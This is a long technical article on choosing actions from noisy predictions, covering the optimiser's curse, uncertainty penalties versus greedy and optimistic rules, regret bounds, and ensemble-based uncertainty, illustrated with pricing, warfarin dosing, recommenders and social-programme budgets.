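This is easiest to illustrate with a decision tree, which sorts past records into groups and predicts the average outcome in the matching group. If a group has N records and the outcomes have noise of standard deviation s, the standard deviation of the prediction is s/√N. The last term is the average distance from the proposed case-action pair to the records in that group.

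Suppose the shop from the earlier example has a group of sales at prices between $9.50 and $10, averaging $9.75. The tree uses this group to predict demand at both $10 and $15, because the shop has no records at higher prices. The standard deviation of predicted demand is the same at both prices, but the average distance from the group's prices is $0.25 at $10 and $5.25 at $15, so only the distance term reflects the lack of sales near $15.

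For linear models, Bertsimas and McCord set λ₂ to zero. Their reason for ordinary least squares is that it is unbiased, which is true if the linear model is correct. For ridge regression and the lasso (a linear regression that sets some coefficients to exactly zero), which are biased, they drop the bias term to keep the computation manageable. But a penalty on the standard deviation alone would not have changed the analyst's bad choice of dose in the earlier example of a straight line fitted to a peak. She had unlimited data, so the standard deviation of her prediction was zero.

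### Why errors on bad actions stop mattering

The main theoretical argument for the penalty takes three steps. Suppose that no prediction is too high by more than λ times its standard deviation, and that the prediction for the best action is not too low by more than that either. If σ is the standard deviation of a prediction, then

true(chosen) ≥ prediction(chosen) − λσ(chosen)

≥ prediction(best) − λσ(best)

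≥ true(best) − 2λσ(best)

The first step holds because the chosen action's prediction exceeds its true value by at most λσ. The second holds because the chosen action has the highest penalised score, and the third because the best action's prediction is below its true value by at most λσ. Regret is therefore at most 2λσ(best). The uncertainty of the other actions does not affect this bound, because a bad action's score is no higher than its true value, however noisy its prediction.

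Bertsimas and McCord prove a version of this for their method. With a probability that the analyst picks in advance, regret is at most twice the penalty on the best action, plus a term that shrinks as each prediction draws on more records. They assume that past decisions depended only on recorded characteristics and chance, and that the model's choice of which records to average did not depend on those records' outcomes. They also assume that the true cost changes by no more than λ₂ per unit of distance, but an analyst will rarely know whether it does.

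*Policy Learning with Confidence* (Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives upper limits on regret for both the penalised and the greedy rule. Suppose there are 100 options with independent normal errors, the best option has a standard error of 0.1, and the largest standard error is 1. The penalised rule with a λ of 3.28 then has a regret of at most 0.49, with a probability of at least 90 per cent. The corresponding limit for the greedy rule is 3.4.

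These are upper limits, so they don't prove that the penalised rule does better in any particular problem, and sometimes it does worse. The limit is also of little use if the best action is poorly measured.

Bertsimas and McCord also construct an example in which the penalty does much better. One action has a cost that the decision maker can measure exactly, and several others have noisy costs with the same average. In the first of two equally likely situations, the exact action costs 0 and the noisy ones average 1. In the second, the exact action costs 1 and the noisy ones average 0.

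With five noisy actions, each tried five times, and a noise standard deviation of 1, the greedy rule makes a mistake 6.2 per cent of the time in the first situation. A penalty of about 1.8 standard errors cuts that to roughly 0.01 per cent. In the second situation, the penalty causes a mistake 0.4 per cent of the time, whereas the greedy rule almost never makes one. Averaged over both situations, the penalty reduces expected regret from 0.031 to 0.002.

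The example favours the penalty because the five noisy actions are either all good or all bad. The greedy rule fails if any bad action looks good by luck, whereas the penalised rule fails only if no good action looks good enough to overcome the penalty.

### Tests on prices and doses

Bertsimas and McCord first tested the method on a simulated shop that sets prices for five products, some of which compete. They trained models on past prices and sales, used each model to choose new prices, and calculated the true expected revenue from those prices. With 2,000 records, adding the penalty to a random forest raised revenue by an average of $270 over 100 training sets.

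The improvement was statistically clear but small. Under the demand formulas in the paper's appendix, the best prices would bring in about $62,000, and $270 is roughly 0.4 per cent of that. Those prices are close to $40, whereas past prices averaged about $10 with a standard deviation of $10. The data therefore covered the best action poorly, and the theorem gives only a weak guarantee in such a case.

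The second test used records of 5,410 patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose varies widely between patients, and too much can cause bleeding. The records include the dose that eventually suited each patient, so Bertsimas and McCord could check any recommended dose against it. They simulated doctors who prescribed according to body mass index and saw a noisy response, then trained models on those prescriptions.

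With 4,000 training patients, the penalty reduced the mean squared error of the recommended doses by 2.2 per cent for a single decision tree, 8.6 per cent for a random forest and 0.5 per cent for the lasso. All three reductions were statistically significant over 100 simulated sets of prescriptions. For the decision tree, the benefit was largest with few training patients. The lasso gained least from the penalty but still gave the best doses at the full sample size, so the choice of model also mattered.

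Neither test reported how far the chosen action's prediction exceeded its result, so they are evidence about regret and say little about disappointment.

### Tests on recommendations

*Pessimistic decision-making for recommender systems* (Jeunen and Goethals, 2022) tests the optimiser's curse more directly. A website predicts how likely a visitor is to click on each item and shows the item with the highest prediction. The predictions are based on records from an earlier version of the system, which showed some items far more often than others, so a rarely shown item can get a high prediction after a few lucky clicks.

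They used a Bayesian form of ridge regression, which gives a posterior mean and variance for each item, and recommended the item with the highest lower bound. This combines shrinkage with an uncertainty penalty. They then ran simulated A/B tests, comparing the click rates of different versions of the system on simulated visitors.

Chen and colleagues (2023) report in their survey, *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, that the lower bound consistently reduced disappointment and could significantly increase the click rate. Jeunen and Goethals found the largest benefits when the earlier system had chosen items with little randomness, when there were few records and when there were many items to choose from. In these conditions, some items have much noisier estimates than others, or a search has more chances to find an estimate that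 is high by luck.

The higher click rate matters more than the lower disappointment, because disappointment is easy to reduce. *Learning and Decision-Making with Data* (Bennouna and Van Parys, 2021) points this out for costs. Adding the same large amount to every estimated cost makes disappointment rare, but it also makes the forecasts useless and leaves the choice unchanged.

Chen and colleagues note that the method assumes the model's predictions are unbiased, given the data, which is unrealistic if the model has the wrong form. The visitors were also simulated, so the improvement could be larger or smaller on a real website.

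Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2022), in *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank*, extended the idea to ranked lists, such as search results.

One of their lower bounds for an item's click rate is

click rate − √(ln(1/δ) / (2 × number of times shown))

where δ is the accepted chance that the true rate is below the bound. With δ at 5 per cent, an item with one click from one showing gets a bound of −0.22. An item with 500 clicks from 1,000 showings gets 0.46, so it ranks far higher despite a recorded click rate of only half as much. The list's own bound follows from those of its items. If each visitor reads down the list until something appeals, for example, the chance of a click is 1 minus the product of the chances that each item fails to appeal, and putting the items' lower bounds into that formula gives a lower bound for the whole list.

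The method outperformed the greedy rule and inverse probability weighting on four real-world datasets. Cief and colleagues expect it to help when the earlier system often showed good items, because those items then have tight bounds and bad items rarely rank above them. It may not help if the estimates are poor everywhere.

### How large should the penalty be?

People usually set a number like λ by holding back some data and seeing which value works best. This is difficult here because the records contain only the outcome of the decision that was made.

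Bertsimas and McCord fill in the missing outcomes with a second model, a random forest trained on the held-back data. They then choose the settings with the lowest sum of prediction error and predicted cost. Like all model-based evaluation, this method depends on the accuracy of the evaluating model. If the second model has the same errors as the first, as in the ridge regression example, the method will select a λ that is too small.

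Some imprecision in λ may not matter much. When Bertsimas and McCord tried many combinations of λ₁ and λ₂ for the warfarin random forest, every one except an extreme choice (100 and 0) beat the unpenalised model. The test used one dataset and one type of model, and they could check the results only because they knew the right doses.

Chernozhukov and colleagues avoid tuning by setting λ according to the confidence the decision maker wants. For 95 per cent confidence, they divide each option's error by its standard error and set λ to the value that the largest of these ratios stays below 95 per cent of the time. For independent normal errors, λ is 1.64 for one option, 1.95 for two, 2.57 for ten and 3.28 for a hundred. Positively correlated errors allow a smaller λ.

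With this λ, all the lower bounds hold at once in 95 per cent of repetitions, so the chosen option's bound holds at least that often without further correction for selection. In case one, the executive would choose A and could say with 95 per cent confidence that it is worth at least 8.0.

The guarantee applies to what she reports, but it does not mean that this λ is the best one for choosing a project. Someone who wants 99 per cent confidence needs a larger penalty and may choose a different project from the same evidence.

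### A budget for social programmes

Chernozhukov and colleagues applied their rule to 14 American social programmes that researchers had evaluated with randomised trials. They measured each programme by its benefit to recipients per dollar of net government spending. A planner can divide the budget among the programmes in any proportion.

Among the eight programmes for people over 25, a set of support services to help people find work had the highest estimate, 1.39. The greedy rule gives that programme the whole budget, although its standard error is 1.11 and its lower bound is −2.14. The penalised rule gives 97 per cent of the budget to Medicaid (public health insurance) for single adults in Oregon, which has an estimate of 1.16 and a standard error of 0.04. Most of the rest goes to job training. The estimated return falls from 1.39 to 1.17, but the lower bound rises to 1.04.

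Shrinkage would probably also rank Medicaid first. If the true returns of such programmes average 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the posterior means are about 1.16 for Medicaid, 1.1 for job training and 0.9 for the support services.

For younger people, however, the penalised rule splits the budget almost evenly between Head Start (a preschool programme) and a grant for students in Wisconsin. The estimates are 1.84 for Head Start and 1.43 for the grant, with standard errors of 0.47 and 0.38. Because the errors in the two estimates are independent, splitting the budget lowers the standard error to about 0.30 and raises the lower bound to 0.76, from 0.48 for Head Start alone.

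A Bayesian who cares only about the average return would never split the budget to reduce uncertainty. The posterior mean of a split is the weighted average of the two posterior means, so it cannot exceed the higher one. With a prior mean and standard deviation of 0.6, for example, the posterior means are 1.37 for Head Start and 1.19 for the grant. Splitting the budget lowers the expected benefit by about 9 cents per dollar. In return, the planner gets a stronger guarantee, which may be worth the loss if she has to defend the decision.

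Chernozhukov and colleagues had to infer the standard errors from published ranges, and they assumed that errors in different studies were independent. Their bounds also account only for sampling error. Other assumptions about children's later earnings give higher estimates for early education, and no λ calculated from the standard errors would reflect that.

### The worst plausible model

*Robust optimisation* means choosing the action with the best worst case. The penalised rule sometimes does exactly this. Suppose the predicted benefit of an action of size t is 2t, and the slope of 2 has a standard error of 0.5. A cautious analyst treats every slope within two standard errors, from 1 to 3, as plausible. In the worst case, the benefit is t. The standard deviation of the prediction is 0.5t, so the penalised score with a λ of 2 is 2t − 2 × 0.5t, which is also t.

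The same algebra works for a linear model with many coefficients if the plausible set is an ellipsoid around the estimates. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses this approach to choose actions with a reward model, which predicts how much people would approve of each action. Its policy maximises the lowest reward over the plausible parameters, which amounts to maximising a lower confidence bound.

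Bennouna and Van Parys consider plausible probability distributions of outcomes instead of plausible coefficients. For each action, they take the highest average cost under any distribution close enough to the recorded data. The recorded distribution is one of these, so the worst-case average is never below the recorded average, and the difference acts as a penalty.

The best penalty adds the least to the estimated cost while keeping the chance of disappointment as low as the decision maker requires. Which penalty is best depends on how fast she wants that chance to fall as records accumulate. If it may fall more slowly than exponentially, the best penalty is proportional to the standard deviation of the recorded costs. If it must fall exponentially, the best choice is to use the worst case over distributions near the data, with closeness measured by entropy. If it must fall faster than that,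 the best choice is classical robust optimisation, which plans for the worst scenario.

This is a good reason to use the standard deviation in the penalty when the aim is a reliable forecast, but it doesn't show that the same penalty minimises regret.

### Ignorance and risk

Penalising uncertainty is different from disliking risk, and the two can favour different investments. Suppose investment C pays either nothing or $20 million with equal probability, and thousands of past cases confirm that it averages $10 million. Investment D pays a fixed but unknown amount, estimated at $10 million with a standard error of $3 million. The uncertainty penalty lowers D's score but hardly changes C's, because C's average is well established. An investor who dislikes risk will worry about C because it pays nothing half the time.

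She may also dislike D because she doesn't know what it will pay, but more data would remove that worry. The payoffs of C have a standard deviation of $10 million, so the standard error of the average is $1 million with 100 past cases and $0.1 million with 10,000. A penalty of two standard errors therefore falls from $2 million to $0.2 million. Her allowance for risk should stay the same, because C's payoffs vary as much as before.

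Penalties for variable outcomes and penalties for imprecise estimates are easy to confuse because their formulas are similar. In 1952 Harry Markowitz proposed choosing investments by weighing their expected return against the variance of the return. Chernozhukov and colleagues use the same mathematics, but their standard deviation measures how imprecise the estimate of the average return is. Bennouna and Van Parys penalise the spread of outcomes, but they give it less weight as the data grow, so their penalty is also for not having enough data.

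A decision maker who cares only about average results therefore has no reason to penalise risk. If she also trusts her posterior means, she has no reason to penalise ignorance either, because choosing the option with the highest posterior mean already gives her the best expected result. The case for the penalty is strongest when she has no reliable prior, or when she must promise a minimum result.

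### Choosing a policy that can pass a test

Many organisations adopt a new policy only if it passes a significance test on held-back data. In their 2025 article, Bastani and colleagues account for this test when choosing a policy. They assume the evaluator will use inverse probability weighting, which becomes noisy when the new policy differs greatly from the past one. Their method uses both the expected gain and the expected *z-score*, which is the gain divided by the standard error of its estimate.

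Suppose an agency assigned 200 people to two programmes by tossing a coin. The better programme improves everyone's outcome by 1 on average. The noise in outcomes has a standard deviation of 1 for half of the people and 5 for the other half. Each policy below sends everyone in the low-noise half to the better programme, and the policies differ only in how they treat the high-noise half. (The figures measure outcomes from the midpoint between the two programmes' averages, and a policy passes if its z-score exceeds 1.96.)

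| Chance that a high-noise person goes to the better programme | Average gain per person | Expected z-score | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.26 | 5.1 | 99.9% |
| 70% | 0.35 | 3.1 | 88% |
| 100% | 0.50 | 2.0 | 50% |

The first policy has the highest possible expected z-score. It barely changes the treatment of the high-noise half, because larger changes there would add more noise than gain. Bastani and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. The policy with the highest expected z-score stays close to the past policy and makes larger changes for people with a large expected gain and little noise. Raising the expected gain above that policy's level lowers the expected z-score.

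If the agency adopts a policy only when it passes, the middle policy does best. Its gain of 0.35 multiplied by its chance of passing is 0.31, compared with 0.26 for the first policy and 0.25 for the last. If the agency would adopt the policy whether or not it passes, it should send everyone to the better programme.

In practice the agency has to predict the gains and the noise with a model fitted to separate training data, and errors in that model can still lead it to choose a poor policy. The later test on the held-back outcomes is still valid, because the method never uses them to choose. Chernozhukov and colleagues don't need a second sample, because they calculate their lower bound from the same estimates they use to choose, but those estimates must be close to unbiased for every option.

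## When does a penalty beat picking the best prediction?

An uncertainty penalty leaves the ranking unchanged when every prediction has the same standard error. The penalised rule can therefore do better or worse than the greedy rule only when the standard errors differ.

### Equal samples

Economists who study how to pick a treatment from trial results call the greedy rule the *empirical success rule*. They often judge a rule by its *worst-case regret*, its highest expected regret over all the true values the treatments might have. This criterion doesn't require a prior. A *minimax-regret* rule minimises worst-case regret.

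No rule has lower worst-case regret than the greedy rule when the treatments' sample averages are independent and normal with the same standard error. Masten (2023), in *Minimax-regret treatment rules with many treatments*, sets out a proof by Bahadur, Goodman and Lehmann. Suppose treatment A has a higher average than treatment B. For every set of true values in which B is better, swapping the values of A and B gives a set under which the data are more probable. Averaged over the two sets, choosing A therefore gives lower regret. A rule that treats all treatments alike has the same expected regret under both sets, so no such rule can have lower expected regret than the greedy rule, whatever the true values are. A rule that favours one treatment can do better when that treatment is best, but its worst-case regret can't be lower than the greedy rule's, because randomly shuffling the treatment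 labels first would make it treat all treatments alike without raising its worst-case regret.

*Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples* (Stoye, 2009) derives exact results for two treatments. The greedy rule is often close to the minimax-regret rule, but the two can differ significantly in small samples and with certain sample designs. *A Note on Minimax Regret Rules with Multiple Treatments in Finite Samples* extends the result for treatment groups of equal size to any number of treatments.

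Charles Manski and Aleksey Tetenov proved two upper limits on the greedy rule's worst-case regret in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules* (2015). *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) gives them in a simple form for K treatments with n people each, where M is the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes:

worst-case regret ≤ M(K − 1)/√(2en)

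worst-case regret ≤ M√(ln K / n)

The limit with K − 1 is tighter for two or three treatments, and the limit with ln K is tighter for four or more. If the outcome is success or failure and each treatment has 100 people, regret is at most 0.043 with two treatments and 0.15 with ten.

These results all concern average regret. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) gives an example of a problem that the average can hide. If a new treatment has 100 successes and 99 failures, and doing nothing is worth zero, the greedy rule treats everyone, but it would treat no one if one of those successes had been a failure. A planner especially worried about large losses may not want a rule this sensitive to a single patient.

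### Unequal samples

Records of past decisions usually contain far more cases of some actions than of others. Masten found that the greedy rule performs poorly in such unbalanced designs, so one might expect a penalty to help.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in theory in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They compared the greedy and penalised rules with an *optimistic rule*, which adds a multiple of the uncertainty to each estimate and picks the action with the highest upper bound. All three rules have nearly the same worst-case regret, even though the data are fixed and optimism can't lead to further learning. If n is the number of trials of the least-tried action, every rule has a worst-case regret of at least a constant times 1/√n, and these three are within a logarithmic factor of that bound.

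This is because, in the worst case, the least-tried action can have whatever true value does the most harm under each rule. The penalised rule does worst when that action is the best one but the penalty keeps it from being chosen, and the optimistic rule does worst when the action is bad but looks promising.

The theorem ignores constant factors, which can matter. Suppose there are only two actions, one with a known value and one whose estimate has a standard error of s. The greedy rule's worst-case regret is 0.17s, reached when the actions' values differ by about 0.75s. The penalised rule with a λ of 2 and the optimistic rule with the same multiplier both have a worst-case regret of 1.05s, about six times as high.

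With many actions, the theorem's upper limit on regret is also very loose. Xiao and colleagues assume that true values lie between 0 and 1 and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With 100 actions, the limit is above 1, the largest regret possible, unless every action has been tried at least about 770 times.

### Which actions have good data

The three rules differ more on particular problems. Xiao and colleagues derived a limit on each rule's regret using two quantities. An action's *gap* is the best action's true value minus its own. Its *margin* is √(2 ln(k/δ)/n), where k is the number of actions, n is the number of trials of that action, and δ is a small chance of error. Each limit is δ plus the minimum, over all actions i, of the rule's expression in the table.

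| Rule | Limit on regret |
|---|---|
| Penalised | gap of i + 2 × margin of i |
| Greedy | gap of i + margin of i + largest margin among actions worse than i |
| Optimistic | gap of i + 2 × largest margin among actions worse than i |

To choose well, the penalised rule needs plenty of data on one good action. The greedy rule also needs plenty of data on all the bad actions, so that none of them can look good by luck. The optimistic rule needs only the data on the bad actions.

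Xiao and colleagues checked this in simulations with 100 actions, whose true values fell from 1 in steps of 0.01. In two of the datasets, one action had 30 per cent of the trials and the other 99 shared the rest equally. That action was the best in one dataset and the tenth best in the other, and the penalised rule had the lowest regret in both. In two other datasets, the best action or a group of the best ones had hardly any trials, and the optimistic rule had the lowest regret.

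They argue that the conditions for the penalty are easier to meet. Suppose five of ten actions, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the other five have one trial each. The penalised rule has a lower limit than the optimistic one for at least 251 of the 252 ways to choose the well-measured five. In simulations, the share of problems on which the penalised rule was the best of the three quickly approached 100 per cent as the number of actions grew. With only two actions, the penalised and optimistic rules were each best about half the time.

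This makes sense if past decision makers tried actions at random, because the best of a large random half of the actions is usually close to the best overall. With 100 actions, it ranks about second on average. But if past decision makers avoided the good actions, out of caution or because those were expensive, the penalised rule will avoid them too.

### One well-measured action and 99 noisy ones

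Suppose one action is worth 0.5 and has been tried 10,000 times, while 99 others are each worth 0.4 and have been tried ten times. Each trial has noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the standard errors are 0.01 and 0.32. The highest of the 99 averages will be about 2.5 standard errors above its true value, at roughly 1.2. The greedy rule therefore almost always picks one of the 99. Its disappointment is 0.8, because the action is worth 0.4 rather than 1.2, and its regret is 0.1, because the best action is worth 0.5.

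A penalty fixes this only if λ exceeds about 2.3, the point at which, on average, the best-looking of the 99 actions scores below the remaining one. The next table shows four values of λ, including 3.28, which makes all 100 lower bounds hold at once with 95 per cent confidence, and 3.9, which comes from Xiao and colleagues' formula with δ at 5 per cent. In the last two columns, the 99 actions are worth 0.6 instead of 0.4, with everything else unchanged.

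| λ | Picks the well-measured action (others worth 0.4) | Regret | Picks the well-measured action (others worth 0.6) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 0.100 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.070 | 0.5% | 0.0005 |
| 3.28 | 98% | 0.002 | 81% | 0.081 |
| 3.9 | 99.8% | 0.0002 | 97% | 0.097 |

When the 99 noisy actions are worth 0.6, a large penalty fails almost as badly as the greedy rule did in the earlier version of the problem. In both versions, the greedy rule picks a noisy action and a large penalty picks the well-measured one, regardless of whether the noisy actions are any good.

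The data do contain that information, because the average of all 99 estimates has a standard error of only 0.03, which is easily small enough to tell 0.4 from 0.6. An analyst who thinks the 99 actions are similar can shrink the 99 estimates towards this average. The estimates differ by about as much as noise alone would produce, so she shrinks them nearly all the way. She then usually picks the well-measured action in the first version and a noisy one in the second. This works only if the 99 actions are alike. If one were worth 0.9 and the rest 0.4, heavy shrinkage could make her miss the better one.

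### Why no rule is best on every problem

Xiao and colleagues also proved that no rule can come within a constant factor of the best achievable regret on every problem. Here, the best achievable regret is the lowest reached by any rule whose worst-case regret is within a constant factor of the minimum possible. For any rule, there are problems on which another rule meeting this condition has a regret lower by an arbitrarily large factor.

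The greedy rule picks whichever of two actions, A and B, has the higher estimate. A rule biased towards A picks B only if B's estimate is ahead by at least one standard error of the difference. If A is truly better by two of these standard errors, the greedy rule picks B 2.3 per cent of the time and the biased rule 0.13 per cent, so the greedy rule's regret is 17 times as high. If A is better by four standard errors, the ratio rises to 110. When B is the better action, the biased rule has the higher regret.

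The ratio in the theorem becomes large only when both regrets are tiny. At four standard errors, the greedy rule picks wrongly about three times in 100,000 and the biased rule about three times in ten million, a difference few decision makers would care about.

In Bertsimas and McCord's example, one action is measured exactly and several others are measured with noise. The noisy actions are either all worse than the exact one by 1 or all better by 1. Bertsimas and McCord prove that with m noisy actions, each tried m times, the ratio of the penalised rule's expected regret to the greedy rule's tends to zero as m grows, but here too both regrets are small.

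When the noisy actions are worse, the greedy rule chooses wrongly if the largest of m standard normal errors exceeds √m. The penalised rule chooses wrongly only if that error exceeds √m + λ√(ln m), with λ at least √2. Both rules' chances of a wrong choice shrink quickly as m grows, but the penalised rule's shrinks faster. With 20 noisy actions and λ at √2, the greedy rule chooses wrongly about eight times in 100,000, and the penalised rule about five times in 100 billion. When the noisy actions are better, the penalised rule chooses wrongly too rarely to affect the average much.

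This is compatible with Xiao and colleagues' theorems. Their worst-case result covers every set of true values, including those where a poorly measured action is better by only a standard error or two and the penalty outweighs that advantage. Bertsimas and McCord average over two situations, and in both the difference of 1 equals more standard errors as trials accumulate. The greedy rule also remains slightly better than the penalised rule in one of the two.

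The penalised rule is also not the best one available in this example. Someone who knew there were only two possible situations could try the exact action once. She could tell from its cost which situation she was in, and would never choose wrongly.

### A criterion that favours the penalty

Xiao and colleagues then looked for a standard under which the penalty does better than picking the best prediction. They divide a rule's regret on each problem by the problem's difficulty, and judge the rule by its largest ratio. They define difficulty as the expected error in estimating the best action's value when you already know which action is best, which is roughly that action's standard error.

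On this scale, the penalised rule's worst ratio is at most a constant times the square root of a logarithm of the number of trials. Whatever the constant, the greedy and optimistic rules each exceed this limit on some problems.

The criterion divides regret by the best action's standard error, so a given regret counts for more when the data measured the best action precisely. In the example with 99 noisy actions worth 0.4, the best action has a standard error of 0.01, and the greedy rule's regret of 0.1 becomes a ratio of 10. When the noisy actions are worth 0.6, the best action has a standard error of 0.32, and the penalised rule's regret of 0.097 becomes a ratio of only 0.3.

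A decision maker loses about 0.1 either way, so she may not accept that weighting. The criterion is most sensible if she thinks past decision makers were competent, because they would then have tried the good actions often. But if they were very good, she may not need a penalty at all. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) notes that copying the most common past action can work extremely well when the best action makes up more than half of the records.

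A more practical argument for the penalty is that many organisations mainly want to avoid doing worse than they do now. Sentenac and colleagues compare each rule with the average result of past decisions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the penalised rule falls short of that average by at most the sum of the square roots of the trial counts, divided by the total number of trials. For the action with 10,000 trials and the 99 with ten each, this limit is about 0.04. For the optimistic rule it is 0.32, because that rule may pick an action with only ten trials.

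*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) proves a related guarantee that the penalised rule does nearly as well as any action the data cover well, even one that is not the best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its version of the rule gives an untried action an estimate of 0 and a penalty of 1, which in effect rules it out. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of rule to introduce decision making from fixed data, including sequences of decisions.

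### When optimism is right

A penalty can be a disadvantage if the decision maker will see the outcome and choose again. If she picks a bad action because its upper bound is high, the new result makes its estimate more precise and tends to lower the upper bound, so after enough trials she stops picking it. But if a penalty makes her wrongly pass over a good action with few trials, she collects no more data on that action and may never pick it.

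Suppose she chooses repeatedly among the same 100 actions, using a multiplier of 3.9 for either rule. If the 99 noisy actions are each worth 0.4, the optimistic rule keeps trying each one until that action's upper bound drops below that of the well-measured action. This takes roughly 780 more trials per action, or 77,000 in total, and loses about 7,700 in value. After that the losses nearly stop. If the 99 are each worth 0.6, the penalised rule will probably start with the well-measured action and stay with it, losing 0.1 every time. Its losses then pass 7,700 after 77,000 rounds and keep growing.

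A busy website might reach 77,000 rounds in a day, so the gains from optimism would soon offset its losses, but an executive who funds one project a year would never make enough decisions for that to happen.

Sentenac and colleagues prove that, for a single choice, the optimistic and penalised rules have the same worst-case regret, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that, over T rounds, the penalised rule's worst-case total regret grows in proportion to T, while the optimistic rule's eventually grows only with √T. But if the data are uneven and few rounds remain, the optimistic rule can do much worse than past decisions did, because it spends those rounds exploring.

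Sentenac and colleagues propose a method that switches between the two rules. It first uses the old data to set a reward level slightly below the best lower bound. Each round with the penalised action should yield more than this level, and the excess is added to an exploration budget. The method picks the optimistic action whenever the budget is large enough to offset the loss if that action turned out to be worth only its lower bound. Otherwise it picks the penalised action. A tuning parameter sets how fast the budget grows, and at zero the method never explores. They prove that the method does nearly as well as the better of the two rules for any number of rounds.

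When there are many actions, trying each one separately still takes a lot of exploration. *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) adapts the method to problems where an action's value is a linear function of its features, such as the price and size of a product. Trying one action then also gives information about others with similar features, so the amount of exploration needed depends on the number of features instead of the number of actions.

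## Can an ensemble supply the uncertainty that a penalty needs?

An uncertainty penalty needs a standard deviation for every prediction. Linear regression has a formula for it, but a neural network or a set of boosted trees usually gives only the prediction. A common solution is to train several models to make the same prediction, called an *ensemble*, and treat their disagreement as the uncertainty.

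The models in an ensemble have to differ somehow. In *bootstrapping*, the analyst trains each model on a new sample of the same size, drawn from the records with replacement, so each sample omits about 37 per cent of the records and repeats some others. With neural networks, she can instead build a *deep ensemble* by training every model on the same records but starting each one from different random weights.

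### From five predictions to one score

Suppose five models each predict the value of two actions, A and B. They predict 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 for A, and 6, 10, 12, 13 and 14 for B.

| Score | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 11 | B |
| 30th percentile | 10 | 10.4 | B |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 9.3 | 7.8 | A |
| Minimum | 9 | 6 | A |

The greedy rule chooses by the mean. With a penalty of λ standard deviations, the choice switches to A once λ exceeds 0.41. Using the lowest prediction requires no λ, but the implied penalty grows with the size of the ensemble. If the predictions are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below their mean, and the lowest of 64 is 2.34 below. The 30th percentile of five predictions is only about 0.4 below, so it works as a mild penalty.

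### What averaging does

Averaging the models' predictions reduces noise. If five models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their mean has a standard deviation of 0.45. With ten equally good options, the greedy rule's expected disappointment then falls from 1.54 to 0.69, even without a penalty.

Penalising disagreement lowers the scores of actions on which the models disagree, without changing the models' errors. A test that compares a single model with a penalised ensemble mixes the effect of the penalty with the effect of averaging. To isolate the penalty, the test should compare the penalised ensemble with the ensemble's mean.

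Neither step removes noise in the records themselves. As *JUCAL* (2026) notes, models trained on the same data are not statistically independent once we treat the data as random. For example, a website might show an item once and get a click. If each bootstrapped model predicts an item's click rate from its average in that model's sample, every model whose sample includes that showing will predict 100 per cent. These predictions are identical even though the item has the least data.

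*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) separates uncertainty from the particular dataset from uncertainty due to random choices in training. It argues that existing methods each capture only part of the total. A deep ensemble trained on one dataset varies only the random choices, so it cannot show how much the predictions would change with different data.

### Errors that all the models share

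Suppose five models share an error with a standard deviation of 2, and each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The error of their mean then has a standard deviation of

√(2² + 1²/5) = √4.2 ≈ 2.05

The shared error moves all five predictions by the same amount, so it doesn't affect their disagreement, which has a standard deviation of about 1. If the analyst divides that by √5 to get a standard error for the mean, she gets 0.45. Averaging hardly helps, because it reduces the error only from 2.24 with a single model to 2 with an unlimited number.

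With ten equally good actions whose errors are independent, the highest mean is about 3.2 too high on average. Subtracting twice the models' disagreement from each mean still leaves the winning score about 1.4 too high. If the analyst knew the correct standard deviation of 2.05, a λ of 2 would make the winning score about 0.9 too low, which is the kind of caution she wanted.

A larger λ could correct the size of the penalty, but not always the ranking of actions. If the models disagree by 1 about each of two actions, but their shared error is 0.5 for one and 4 for the other, both actions get the same penalty whatever the value of λ.

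Shared errors can come from the data, the features or the type of model. The straight line fitted to a peak is an extreme case, because with unlimited data every bootstrapped line predicts 99.5 for a dose whose true outcome is 0. The same problem occurs with limited data in the ridge regression that the agency used to choose between locations A and B. Suppose the agency has 1,000 records, ten of them from A, and both the true effect of the score and the noise in outcomes equal 1. The next table gives the error in the predicted effect at A and two estimates of its uncertainty.

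| Weight of the ridge penalty | Systematic error | Disagreement of bootstrapped models | Standard deviation from the ridge formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

With the heavy penalty, all the models split the coefficient almost evenly, so they give nearly the same wrong answer. With the light penalty, the error is smaller and the models disagree about ten times as much, so their disagreement is a fair indication of the error. The less accurate models therefore look more certain. This may be why resampling removed most of the false gain for only one type of model in Bastani and colleagues' refugee simulation.

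Flexible models have this problem too. Jiménez and colleagues trained a deep ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where the data have almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where they are noisy. Regularisation made the networks miss the oscillations. They disagreed little there, and the misfit appeared in their estimate of the data noise instead. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) describes a similar bias in networks that predict particle-scattering amplitudes. It traces the bias to the networks' limited ability to represent the function, and reports that an ensemble could not remove it.

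### How much error do real models share?

Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, measured shared error in six language models that predicted how people in 12 countries would answer 60 survey questions. The part common to all six made up 58 per cent of the error variance. That figure slightly overstates the shared error, because Zerhoudi defines the common part as the average error of the six models, which would account for 17 per cent of the variance even if their errors were independent.

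About 65 per cent of this shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled when Zerhoudi compared two countries. Disagreement between the models was therefore better at identifying bad estimates of differences between countries than bad estimates for single countries. Given one bad and one good estimate, disagreement was larger for the bad one 87 per cent of the time for differences and 71 per cent for single countries.

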